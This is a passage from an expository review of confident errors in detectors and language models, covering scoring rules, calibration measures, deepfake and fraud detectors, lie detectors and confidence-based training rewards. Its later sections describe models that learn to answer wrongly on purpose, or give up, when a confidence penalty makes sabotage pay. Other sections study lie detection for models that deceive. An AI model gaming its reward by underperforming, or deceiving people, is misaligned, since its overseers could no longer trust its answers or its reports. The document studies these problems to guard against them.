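A more important discrepancy is that the original software averages the squared differences over the classes instead of summing them, but leaves the penalty unchanged. Relative to the summed score, the penalty is effectively K − 1, or 9 with ten classes. With a penalty that large, the score ranks models almost entirely by how many errors they make.

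During training, a developer saves several versions of a network and keeps the one with the best score on held-out data. Ahmadian and colleagues reported that versions chosen using their scores had higher F1, a measure of classification quality that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of target cases found.

The follow-up tested whether the size of the surcharge matters for this. Ahmadian trained networks on two sets of images with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), in four versions of varying difficulty and with five training runs per version. The surcharge affected only which saved network was kept. These are the averages for the four versions in which there was enough room for improvement:

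| Surcharge on the Brier score | F1, averaged over classes | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 |
| Just above the smallest sufficient (0.4) | 0.640 | 0.208 |
| Published (0.9) | 0.648 | 0.225 |
| As in the original software (9) | 0.653 | 0.247 |

Larger surcharges selected networks that were less well calibrated but classified slightly better, though the improvement in F1 could easily be chance. Across the eight combinations of dataset and difficulty, F1 was 0.0036 lower with the smallest sufficient surcharge than with the published one (95% interval from 0.0092 lower to 0.0020 higher). The difference was significant in an analysis that treated all 90 pairs of selections as independent, but many of those pairs came from the same training runs. On a further dataset with 47 classes, larger surcharges brought no improvement.

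The experiment also can't show whether the ordering of right and wrong verdicts caused any benefit. For comparison, Ahmadian included a weighted average of the Brier score and the error rate, which was supposed to lack the ordering property. But this average equals the Brier score with a surcharge, multiplied by a constant, and it had the property at every weight tested except zero. Choosing networks directly by error rate or F1 did about as well as the largest surcharges, so a developer who only wants better classification doesn't need this kind of score.

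A flat surcharge is also the wrong way to penalize overconfidence, because it adds as much for an error at 0.51 confidence as for one at 0.99. A and B have 100 errors each, so a surcharge of 1 per error raises both Brier scores by 0.1, to 0.184 and 0.196. B's score was 15% worse than A's before the surcharge and is only 7% worse after it.

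## How often real detectors are confidently wrong

Published tests of real detectors mostly report the ECE or the AUROC, which measure confident errors only indirectly. The tests still show fairly clearly that such errors become common when cases stop resembling the ones the detector learned from. The best measurements of this come from deepfake detection.

### Deepfakes from unfamiliar generators

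In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors that output the probability that a video frame is fake. All three were trained on face swaps. Biswas ran them on frames from up to 21 generators, the programs that make the fakes. Some of these generators swap faces, while others animate an existing face or synthesize a new one.

The AUROC, here the chance that a fake frame scores higher than a real one, ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 over 61 combinations of detector and generator. The ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 and was highest where the AUROC was lowest. The correlation between the two was −0.98 for two of the detectors and −0.95 for the third, where −1 would put every generator on a straight line. Here are four of the generators with Xception, the main detector in the study:

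| Generator | Kind of fake | AUROC | ECE as reported | ECE after recalibration on this generator | ECE after recalibration on familiar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | face swap | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| DDIM | whole face | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.180 |
| DiT | whole face | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.015 | 0.432 |
| PixArt | whole face | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.024 | 0.514 |

This ECE compares the probability of "fake" with the share of frames that are fake, so it doesn't directly measure confidence in the verdict. But about 83% of the test frames were fake, so an error as large as PixArt's 0.58 must come mainly from probabilities that were too low. If the whole error came from this, the average probability of "fake" was about 0.83 − 0.58 = 0.25. That would mean Xception called most PixArt frames real, with some confidence, when most of them were fake.

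The high share of fakes doesn't explain the pattern. When Biswas recomputed the ECE on equal numbers of real and fake frames, its correlations with AUROC were still between −0.85 and −0.99. The images from some generators weren't simply harder to calibrate on, either. On four generators, a version of Xception trained on animated faces had an AUROC of only 0.26 to 0.46, while the face-swap version had 0.65 to 0.95 on the same images. The animated-face version's ECE was correspondingly high. Detectors had somewhat higher ECEs on newer generators, but the correlation between ECE and release date fell from 0.30 to 0.01 after controlling for AUROC.

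### What labels repair

A modest number of labelled frames from an unfamiliar generator is enough to recalibrate a detector for it. Biswas fitted a recalibration function on half of each generator's frames and tested it on the other half, with no person appearing in both. After recalibration, the ECE was between 0.008 and 0.060 for all 61 combinations. About 100 labelled frames typically reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.05.

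A recalibrated detector may still be useless. If it can't tell a generator's fakes from real frames, it reports about 0.83 for every frame, as detector P does. Murphy's decomposition confirms this. After recalibration, the calibration term was at most 0.0054 for every combination, whatever the AUROC, but resolution was much higher for generators the detector could recognize.

Operators usually have no labels for a new generator. To simulate this, Biswas fitted one recalibration function to six familiar face-swap generators and applied it unchanged to all 21. The mean ECE was 0.033 where the AUROC was above 0.85, and 0.451 where it was below 0.60. Three standard recalibration methods gave nearly identical results. For one generator, RDDM, the recalibration function doubled the ECE from 0.150 to 0.303.

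An earlier version of the paper concluded that labels could not repair calibration on unfamiliar generators, but this conclusion came from a mistake in how the software computed the ECE. The software sorted frames by probability and cut the list into bins of equal size. When many frames had the same probability, it kept them in their original order, which had all the real frames together and all the fake ones together. For example, Detector P's 100 verdicts all have a confidence of 0.90, and 90 are right. If the right ones come first and the list is cut into ten bins of ten, nine bins are entirely right (a gap of 0.10) and one is entirely wrong (a gap of 0.90). The ECE comes out as 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18, although P is perfectly calibrated.

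On one of the real datasets, the mistake produced an ECE of 0.268 instead of the correct 0.008. It also produced apparent differences in calibration between demographic groups. After the correction, none was distinguishable from chance, though the data covered only 70 people. Anyone who computes an ECE with equal-sized bins should check how the software treats ties, especially after isotonic regression, which creates many.

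### Tracking competence without labels

An operator without labels can still monitor the detector's probabilities. Biswas averaged the entropy of Xception's reported probabilities over each generator's frames. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1, so a high average means that many of the probabilities were well away from 0 and 1. Of the 21 generators, 14 had an ECE above 0.1 with the borrowed recalibration. When each of these 14 was paired with each of the other seven, the one with the higher ECE also had the higher average entropy in nearly every pair (AUROC 0.99, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.00).

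That result covers one detector and 21 generators. Entropy fell as competence rose for all three detectors, but the correlation was only −0.38 for EfficientNet-B4, compared with −0.84 for Xception and −0.95 for a detector based on the image model CLIP. An alternative signal, the statistical distance between the new scores and scores on familiar data, was worse. It rose with competence on Xception (0.96) and fell with it on the other two (−0.34 and −0.94), so an alarm tuned on one detector would flag the wrong generators on another. Part of that reversal may have occurred because the CLIP detector used a different set of familiar data.

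Biswas also compared sending reviewers whole batches from generators on which the detector had low estimated competence with sending them single frames that had low confidence. Batches worked better for Xception and EfficientNet-B4, while single frames worked better for the CLIP detector, which recognized more of the generators. The batch method requires the operator to know which frames came from the same source, and a platform receiving a mixed stream of uploads may not know this.

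### Fake profiles that copy real users

Fraud detection shows a similar link between AUROC and ECE. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, studied fake user profiles that fraudsters create to push products in a recommender system. Their detector reads the numerical representation of each profile inside the recommender and converts it into a probability that the profile is fake. They tried ten combinations of dataset and attack with eight runs each, of which these are five:

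| Data and attack | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, simple fake profiles | 1.000 | 0.006 |
| MovieLens, generated profiles with varied rating styles | 0.945 | 0.090 |
| CiaoDVD, easier attack | 0.877 | 0.177 |
| Musical Instruments, harder attack | 0.805 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens, copies of real users | 0.494 | 0.374 |

In all ten cases, ECE was at most 0.09 when AUROC was 0.94 or more, and between 0.18 and 0.37 when AUROC was below 0.88. In the attack that reduced detection to chance, each fake profile copied a real user's history and added one to three products. The recommender's representation depends only on which items a user rated, so a copy looks almost identical to its original. The copies were still detectable in the raw data, where a simple check for profiles with nearly the same items as another profile had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97.

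The ECE alone can't establish Swarup and colleagues' claim that the detector is confidently wrong on the hard attacks. Only about 4.7% of the MovieLens test profiles were fake. If the detector had given every profile a 0.42 probability of being fake, its ECE would be about 0.37, but it would be underconfident, because it would call every profile genuine with a confidence of 0.58 and be right 95% of the time. The reliability diagram is better evidence. For the copied profiles, it is flat near the base rate, so profiles with a high reported probability of being fake were hardly more likely to be fake than the rest. The number of profiles that received such probabilities matters just as much, and the ECE doesn't show it.

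The ECE of 0.374 is also oddly large. A recalibration function fitted to an uninformative score should predict roughly the base rate, as it did for deepfakes, and have an ECE close to zero. Swarup and colleagues fitted a logistic function on their training profiles, so some of the error probably comes from a difference between the training and test profiles rather than from the attack.

Another version of their detector learned a single number for how much confidence to place in its evidence. The number averaged 0.39 on the simple fakes, 0.69 on the varied ones and 0.55 on the copies. Detection failed completely on the copies, but an operator couldn't have told that from a value of 0.55.

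### Errors in both directions on machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text can be almost certain and still wrong on unfamiliar material. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model, to separate human from machine text. It did very well on text like its training data. They then trained it on nine of the ten domains in a large collection and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. Its reported probabilities stayed close to 0 or 1, and it confidently labelled most of the human-written text as machine-written. The test set held equal numbers of human and machine texts, so at most two thirds of the texts it labelled machine-written actually were.

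The entropy alarm that worked for deepfakes would probably miss this failure. It depends on the detector's confidence falling on unfamiliar cases, and this detector's confidence mostly didn't fall.

A high AUROC can also hide confident errors. One of the detectors that Shen and colleagues trained on a small set of GPT-3.5 texts had an AUROC of 0.92 on a different collection. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught only 4.2% of the machine texts. It scored 1 in 100 human texts as more machine-like than about 96% of the machine texts. Training on several collections together helped but left a large gap, and adapting the detector with a few labelled examples from the new domain also helped only partly.

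On mathematical writing, detectors can make the opposite error and miss machine text. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, took proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had language models rewrite them. They ran Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, on the text extracted from the PDFs, and it caught 32% of the proofs by frontier models. Pangram's makers report that it catches over 99% of machine text and flags 0.004% of human text, but they exclude mathematical prompts from that evaluation.

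Much of the problem was Pangram's threshold. When Huang and colleagues reset it to flag 0.1% of the human passages, the detection rate rose to 66% on extracted text and from 36% to 88% on the original LaTeX source. Pangram therefore scored most machine-written proofs above nearly all human ones, but many of those scores fell below its usual threshold. The reset threshold is imprecise because 0.1% of the 3,000 human passages is only three passages.

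Mathematical text isn't inherently hard to classify. Huang and colleagues trained three detectors on it, one each for LaTeX source, extracted text and page images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, these caught 94%, 88% and 92% of the proofs by frontier models, respectively. But detection rates don't measure how confident the detectors were in their remaining errors. *AGENT-X* (2025) does report a calibration error (ECE), which was 0.10 for the stated confidences of DeepSeek's chat model when it was prompted to classify texts without style guidelines.

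Unfamiliar data don't push errors in a consistent direction. RoBERTa flagged human writing as machine-written, Pangram passed machine-written proofs as human, and Xception passed fake faces as real. Lowering the confidence of every flag on unfamiliar material would have helped RoBERTa but made Pangram and Xception worse. Moving all the probabilities towards the base rate would be safer, but it would send many more cases to a person.

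### Lie detectors and suspicion scores

Lie detectors for language models also do worse on unfamiliar cases, but the main recent study doesn't measure their confidence. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples of models lying or telling the truth in 12 settings, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake. They trained Google's Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking models without this training.

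Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC so that poor calibration wouldn't affect the result. That makes sense for testing whether the detectors had learned to recognize lying in general, but AUROC doesn't measure how often they are confidently wrong. Stretching a detector's probabilities from 0.45–0.55 to 0.01–0.99 without changing their order would leave its AUROC the same but turn many hesitant errors into confident ones.

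The labels would complicate any measurement of confident errors. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about each case. GPT-5 was the best of five models that Hopkins and colleagues considered as judges, but it agreed with a human annotator on only 60% of examples in one category and 70% in another, with ten examples in each. The judges also scored each example from 1 to 100 for how likely it was to be a lie. Hopkins and colleagues report how often the judges' verdicts agreed with other labels, but not how well the scores were calibrated.

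*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports a proper score, the Brier score. Language models played 100 games of Werewolf, in which some players hide their role and the others try to expose them. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 depending on the role, and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.58.

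The paper calls the suspicion scores underconfident. They were too low on average, between 48% and 61%, while speakers marked 69% of statements as deceptive. But the models were also overconfident about individual statements. A player who always reported 0.5 would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the share of deceptive statements, and one who always reported 0.69 would have about 0.21. The models did worse than both, so their suspicion scores must have moved away from 0.5 in the wrong direction often enough, or far enough, to raise the Brier score more than moves in the right direction lowered it.

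This evidence is weak, though, because the only record of whether a statement was deceptive is the speaker's own account. The paper also gives the observers' accuracy as 52%, but its counts of right and wrong verdicts imply 57%. By the same counts, an observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

### A database check and a model's stated confidence

An outside check can supply a better-calibrated confidence than the model being checked. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on over 500 questions about chemical compounds and materials. Its verifier extracts claims, such as a molecular formula, from the models' answers and looks them up in scientific databases. The verifier's trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. This score had an expected calibration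 error (ECE) of 0.093 in predicting whether the model's claims were correct, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. Platt scaling, fitted on half the labelled data, reduced the verifier's ECE to 0.060. The fairer comparison is between 0.093 and 0.139, since neither used those labels for fitting.

Here too, the errors were concentrated in unfamiliar material. The models gave the wrong formula for none of the best-known compounds and for 58% of the most recent ones. When a model was wrong about one of these rare compounds, it tended to give different formulas if asked eight times, and this disagreement caught 86% of the errors. For formation energies, which are numbers, the same signal was nearly useless with Claude Sonnet 5 because it flagged 94% of the model's correct values.

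A database check can also be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. At first the verifier flagged 116 values for band gaps, a property of semiconductors, but 107 were correct. The models' answers were experimental values, while the database held theoretical ones, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. The check returns only pass or fail, so its output did not distinguish the 107 false alarms from the correct flags.

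Polat and colleagues also had a language model judge the same claims. They compared its precision and recall with the verifier's, but not its calibration, so we can't tell from the study whether the judge was confident when it was wrong.

### Confident errors in question answering

The most direct count of confident errors comes from question-answering models, which aren't detectors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six frontier models a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. Each answer needed a confidence rating from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and 120 of these (72%) were rated 80 or above. Another 14 wrong answers had no usable confidence rating.

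The 72% figure depends heavily on the grading. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, and the share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading.

Like overconfidence while wrong, the share also doesn't show how frequent the errors are. GPT-5.6 Sol made 24 of its 26 errors (92%) at 80 or above. A calibrated model with the same confidences would have had a similar share, about 82%, but only about three errors in total. The table therefore gives the number of errors among answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, along with the number expected if the average confidence had been accurate:

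| Model | Folder | Answers at 90–100 | Mean stated confidence | Wrong | Wrong if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5 | 21 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | irrelevant documents added | 118 | 98.4 | 22 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | irrelevant documents added | 81 | 93.5 | 9 | 5.3 |

Sánchez presents these two models as the extremes of the six in how they spread their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than ten times as many errors as its confidence implied, and about 20 of its 22 errors would have to be grading mistakes to remove the gap. Claude Fable 5's excess is small enough to be chance or grading error. Adding irrelevant documents hardly changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result at this level, so its overconfidence didn't depend on the harder search.

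### Base rates, definitions and labels

It would be wrong to rank these systems by their ECEs. Consider a detector that knows nothing and reports a probability of 0.5 for every case. If the ECE compares this probability with the share of cases in the target class, as it does for the deepfakes and the fake profiles, the result depends entirely on the base rate:

| Study | Target class | Share of cases | ECE of a constant 0.5 |
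|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | fake frame | 83% | 0.33 |
| Swarup and colleagues, MovieLens | fake profile | 4.7% | 0.45 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | lie | 50% | 0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | deceptive statement | 69% | 0.19 |

The ECEs of the chemistry verifier and its models are based on a different probability, that a claim is correct, so an ECE of 0.139 there can't be compared directly with one of 0.177 for fake profiles on CiaoDVD. Comparisons within a study, such as the same deepfake detector on different generators, are safer because the definition and the base rate stay roughly the same.

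Label quality also differs. A deepfake researcher knows which frames are fake because a program made them. People often have to judge whether a language model lied, and even factual questions can have faulty answer keys. In the audit by Sánchez, one key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Models from three companies sometimes mentioned it and received credit. Models from the other three companies never mentioned it, and the grader marked all 18 of their answers wrong.

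## Penalising confident errors in the training loss or reward

Training a detector on a score can improve the score without improving the detector's judgement. An ordinary classifier has few ways to do this, because its cases and labels are fixed and training can change only its probabilities. A language model also produces the answer, so training can reduce the penalty for confident errors by making the model answer wrongly on purpose and report no confidence.

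### How different losses act on a confident error

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. For a two-class detector with raw score *s* and confidence *c* = σ(*s*), the derivative of the loss with respect to *s* shows how strongly one verdict pulls the confidence up or down. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the average log score. Under this loss, a wrong verdict pulls the confidence down with strength *c*, and a right one pulls it up with strength 1 − *c*. At a confidence of 0.9, one error pulls down by 0.9 and nine right verdicts pull up by 0.1 each, so the pulls balance when nine verdicts in ten are right. Training therefore settles on a confidence equal to the true frequency of right verdicts.

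Developers can penalise confident errors by multiplying the cross-entropy of wrong verdicts by a weight that grows with confidence. Dawood and colleagues used a loss of this kind in 2023 to train classifiers of heart scans. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, instead mainly reduces the influence of cases that the network already gets right with high confidence. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the network gives the true class and γ is often 2.

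The table shows how strongly a wrong verdict pushes confidence down. The weighted loss uses an example weight of 1 + *c*, which is held constant when taking the derivative.

| Confidence in the wrong verdict | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Focal loss (γ = 2) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
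| 0.999 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.002 |

The log penalty has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the raw score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The Brier gradient almost vanishes near certainty, so a classifier trained on the Brier score can stay confidently wrong about a case for a long time. For any proper rule with threshold weight w(*c*), the gradient for an error has magnitude *c*²w(*c*), and the Brier weight falls to zero as *c* approaches 1.

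On very confident errors, focal loss has about the same gradient as cross-entropy. It mainly affects right verdicts. At a confidence of 0.9, the logit gradient that pushes confidence up drops from 0.1 to 0.003. Neither focal loss nor the weighted loss is a proper scoring rule. For verdicts that are right 90% of the time, the weighted loss is minimised at a confidence of 0.83 and focal loss at 0.69. For verdicts that are right 98% of the time, the minima are at 0.96 and 0.81.

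This understatement can still be useful, because large networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly. If a network gets every training case right, cross-entropy keeps pushing its confidence towards 1, even if it will be wrong on a tenth of new cases. A loss that favours lower confidence counteracts this, but the size of the correction depends on the formula, not on the network's error rate on new cases. The understatement will therefore cancel the overconfidence only by luck or by tuning γ on held-out data.

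### Recalibration after training

Recalibration changes the confidences a network reports without changing the network itself. Temperature scaling replaces σ(*s*) with σ(*s*/*T*), where a developer chooses the constant *T* on held-out data. Platt scaling uses σ(*as* + *b*). When *T* and *a* are positive, both methods preserve the ranking of cases by class probability, so the AUROC over classes stays the same. Temperature scaling also preserves every two-class verdict, but Platt scaling can change a verdict because the offset *b* can move a case across the 0.5 cutoff.

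Recalibration doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it can't repair detector B, which is wrong 10% of the time at both 0.98 and 0.82 confidence. The temperature with the best log score, about 1.29, changes these confidences to 0.95 and 0.76. The log score improves slightly, from 0.380 to 0.368, but the ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.095, because a temperature above 1 lowers both confidences and the 0.82 was already too low. B's confidences are unrelated to its errors, so Platt scaling assigns 0.90 to every verdict. This turns B into detector P, which is calibrated but has no discrimination. Only further training can turn B into A, because the network would have to learn which of its verdicts are doubtful.

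Recalibration is nevertheless the safer first step for a detector that already ranks its verdicts well. It needs few labels and, with a single temperature, cannot make any verdict worse. Its weakness is that a correction fitted on familiar generators can leave large errors on unfamiliar ones, as Biswas found with deepfakes.

### Why rewarding correctness alone breeds overconfidence

Language models first learn to predict text, using a cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning then makes the model's well-rewarded answers more likely. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that cross-entropy training favours calibrated probabilities and reinforcement learning destroys them.

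Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and "yes" is the right answer to 70% of them. Let π be its probability of answering "yes". Cross-entropy is lowest at π = 0.7, the true frequency. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π. This is the linear score again, and it is highest at the end of the range, π = 1. In practice the learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that earn more than average, and nothing in the reward stops this at 0.7. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The method rewards a growing gap between the two, regardless of how probable either one is in absolute terms.

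Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the same ratio for "Yes". In several open models, this confidence was close to 0 where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. GLM4-9B was an exception, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks.

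A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, were trained on the same data with three methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.806 to 0.879. Preference optimization and more reinforcement learning both made the model's confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the improvement from fine-tuning may be smaller on other material.

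The source of the training answers also mattered. Fine-tuning on the original solutions to a set of school maths problems cut the model's accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

A reward for correctness doesn't depend on the confidence that a model states in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, rewarding only correctness, and then asked it for its confidence. It was right 63.0% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that always claimed certainty would get the same scores, because both would equal its 37% error rate.

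It is less clear whether the reward caused this. The model was already very overconfident before training, with an ECE of 0.53 and an accuracy of 39.7%, so its ECE on these questions improved as it learned to answer more of them. On six other sets of questions, its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while its accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after), which is evidence of a modest increase in overconfidence.

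### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues then made the stated confidence part of the reward. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *c*. Its reward is

$$R = \text{outcome} - (c - \text{outcome})^2$$

A right answer (outcome 1) therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one (outcome 0) earns −*c*².

If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the best confidence to report is *q*, because the Brier penalty is proper and the first term doesn't depend on *c*. Reporting *q* earns *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² on average. Since *q*² rises with *q*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and deliberate nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

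For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of these and left irrelevant ones in place, so that some questions could not be answered from the text. Here is how the new reward compares with the correctness reward, alone and with a second model trained afterwards to predict whether each answer was right:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
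|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty removed almost all the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets, the ECE was still high at 0.21, and the model could give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

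The new reward's advantage is smaller against the second model, which is a fairer comparison than the untreated one. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward and the second model both gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for rewarding correctness alone, but the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67). A short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning closed that gap but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

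The improvement came more from the reward than from the extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on familiar questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to do the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When answering wrongly on purpose pays

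A developer who wants fewer confident errors might double the Brier penalty. Unlike doubling the charge for wrong answers alone, this keeps the rule proper, but it can make a wrong answer more profitable than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues worked out when this happens. They let a right answer earn f(*c*) and a wrong one g(*c*), and require three things:

- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls.
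- **Proper scoring:** for an answer with a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *q*.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest report rises with *q*.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so a developer only has to check proper scoring and best effort. Best effort removes the incentive for sabotage. If the expected reward were higher at some lower chance of being right, the model could reach that lower chance by answering some questions with gibberish and still be perfectly calibrated.

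The proof starts from the expected reward, *q*f(*c*) + (1 − *q*)g(*c*). Under proper scoring its derivative with respect to *c* must be zero at *c* = *q*, which ties the slopes of the two rewards together:

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} = h(c)$$

The derivative then simplifies to (*c* − *q*)h(*c*). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until *c* reaches *q* and falls afterwards, as it should. Now let M(*q*) = *q*f(*q*) + (1 − *q*)g(*q*) be the expected reward of an honest report. Differentiating it gives

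$$M'(q) = f(q) - g(q) + \bigl[q f'(q) + (1-q) g'(q)\bigr]$$

The link between the slopes makes the bracket zero, so M′(*q*) = f(*q*) − g(*q*). Honest effort is rewarded as long as a right answer scores higher than a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of zero, so we only need to check that f(0) is at least as large as g(0).

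The reward of Damani and colleagues passes, since f(0) = g(0) = 0. With a doubled Brier term, a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one −2*c*². Then f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0, so at zero confidence the model is better off being wrong. These are the expected rewards for an honest report:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus Brier | Minus doubled Brier | Minus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
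| 0 (deliberate nonsense) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under the doubled Brier term, attempting a question with a 25% chance of success and reporting that confidence honestly loses 0.13 on average, while writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Giving up is therefore the better policy whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the log score subtracted at full weight, that threshold is about 65%.

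If the Brier penalty has *k* times its normal weight, a model earns more reward by giving up when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/*k*, so the penalty is safe up to *k* = 1. No weight makes the log score safe, because −ln *c* grows without limit as *c* approaches zero, and a right answer at very low confidence can always earn less than a wrong one. A floor on confidence solves this problem. Tan and colleagues let the model state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and converted 0 to a confidence of 1/202. With the log term multiplied by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the model can express.

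### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with these rewards on four sets of questions and split the results by difficulty. One set, a modified HotpotQA similar to the one Damani and colleagues used, leaves out two sources at random from each question. Questions that lose a relevant source are harder.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
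|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.419 | 0.323 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.398 | 0.312 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| Correctness minus log score | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log score | 0.627 | 0.209 | 0.426 | 0.314 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.611 | 0.192 | 0.292 | 0.317 |

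With no reward for correctness, the model learned to get almost everything wrong. The doubled Brier term cut accuracy on modified HotpotQA by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of such runs, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level with both the doubled Brier term and the full log score.

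The incentive didn't always produce the behaviour. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term had no visible effect, even on hard problems, which the model solved only a third of the time. That average could combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it never solves, and giving up gains little on either kind. On the unmodified HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.651 with the doubled Brier term and 0.657 with correctness alone. Tan and colleagues leave open when the behaviour appears. They also warn that it can go unnoticed, because overall accuracy may still rise if the model gives up on hard questions while improving on easy ones. Anyone who trains with a confidence penalty should therefore track accuracy separately by difficulty.

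Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good training, either. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy when only correctness is rewarded, but on DeepMath the Brier-log hybrid lowered accuracy from 0.531 to 0.331 on easy problems and from 0.419 to 0.292 on hard ones. Its steep penalty for confident errors may make learning harder even though sabotage doesn't increase the reward.

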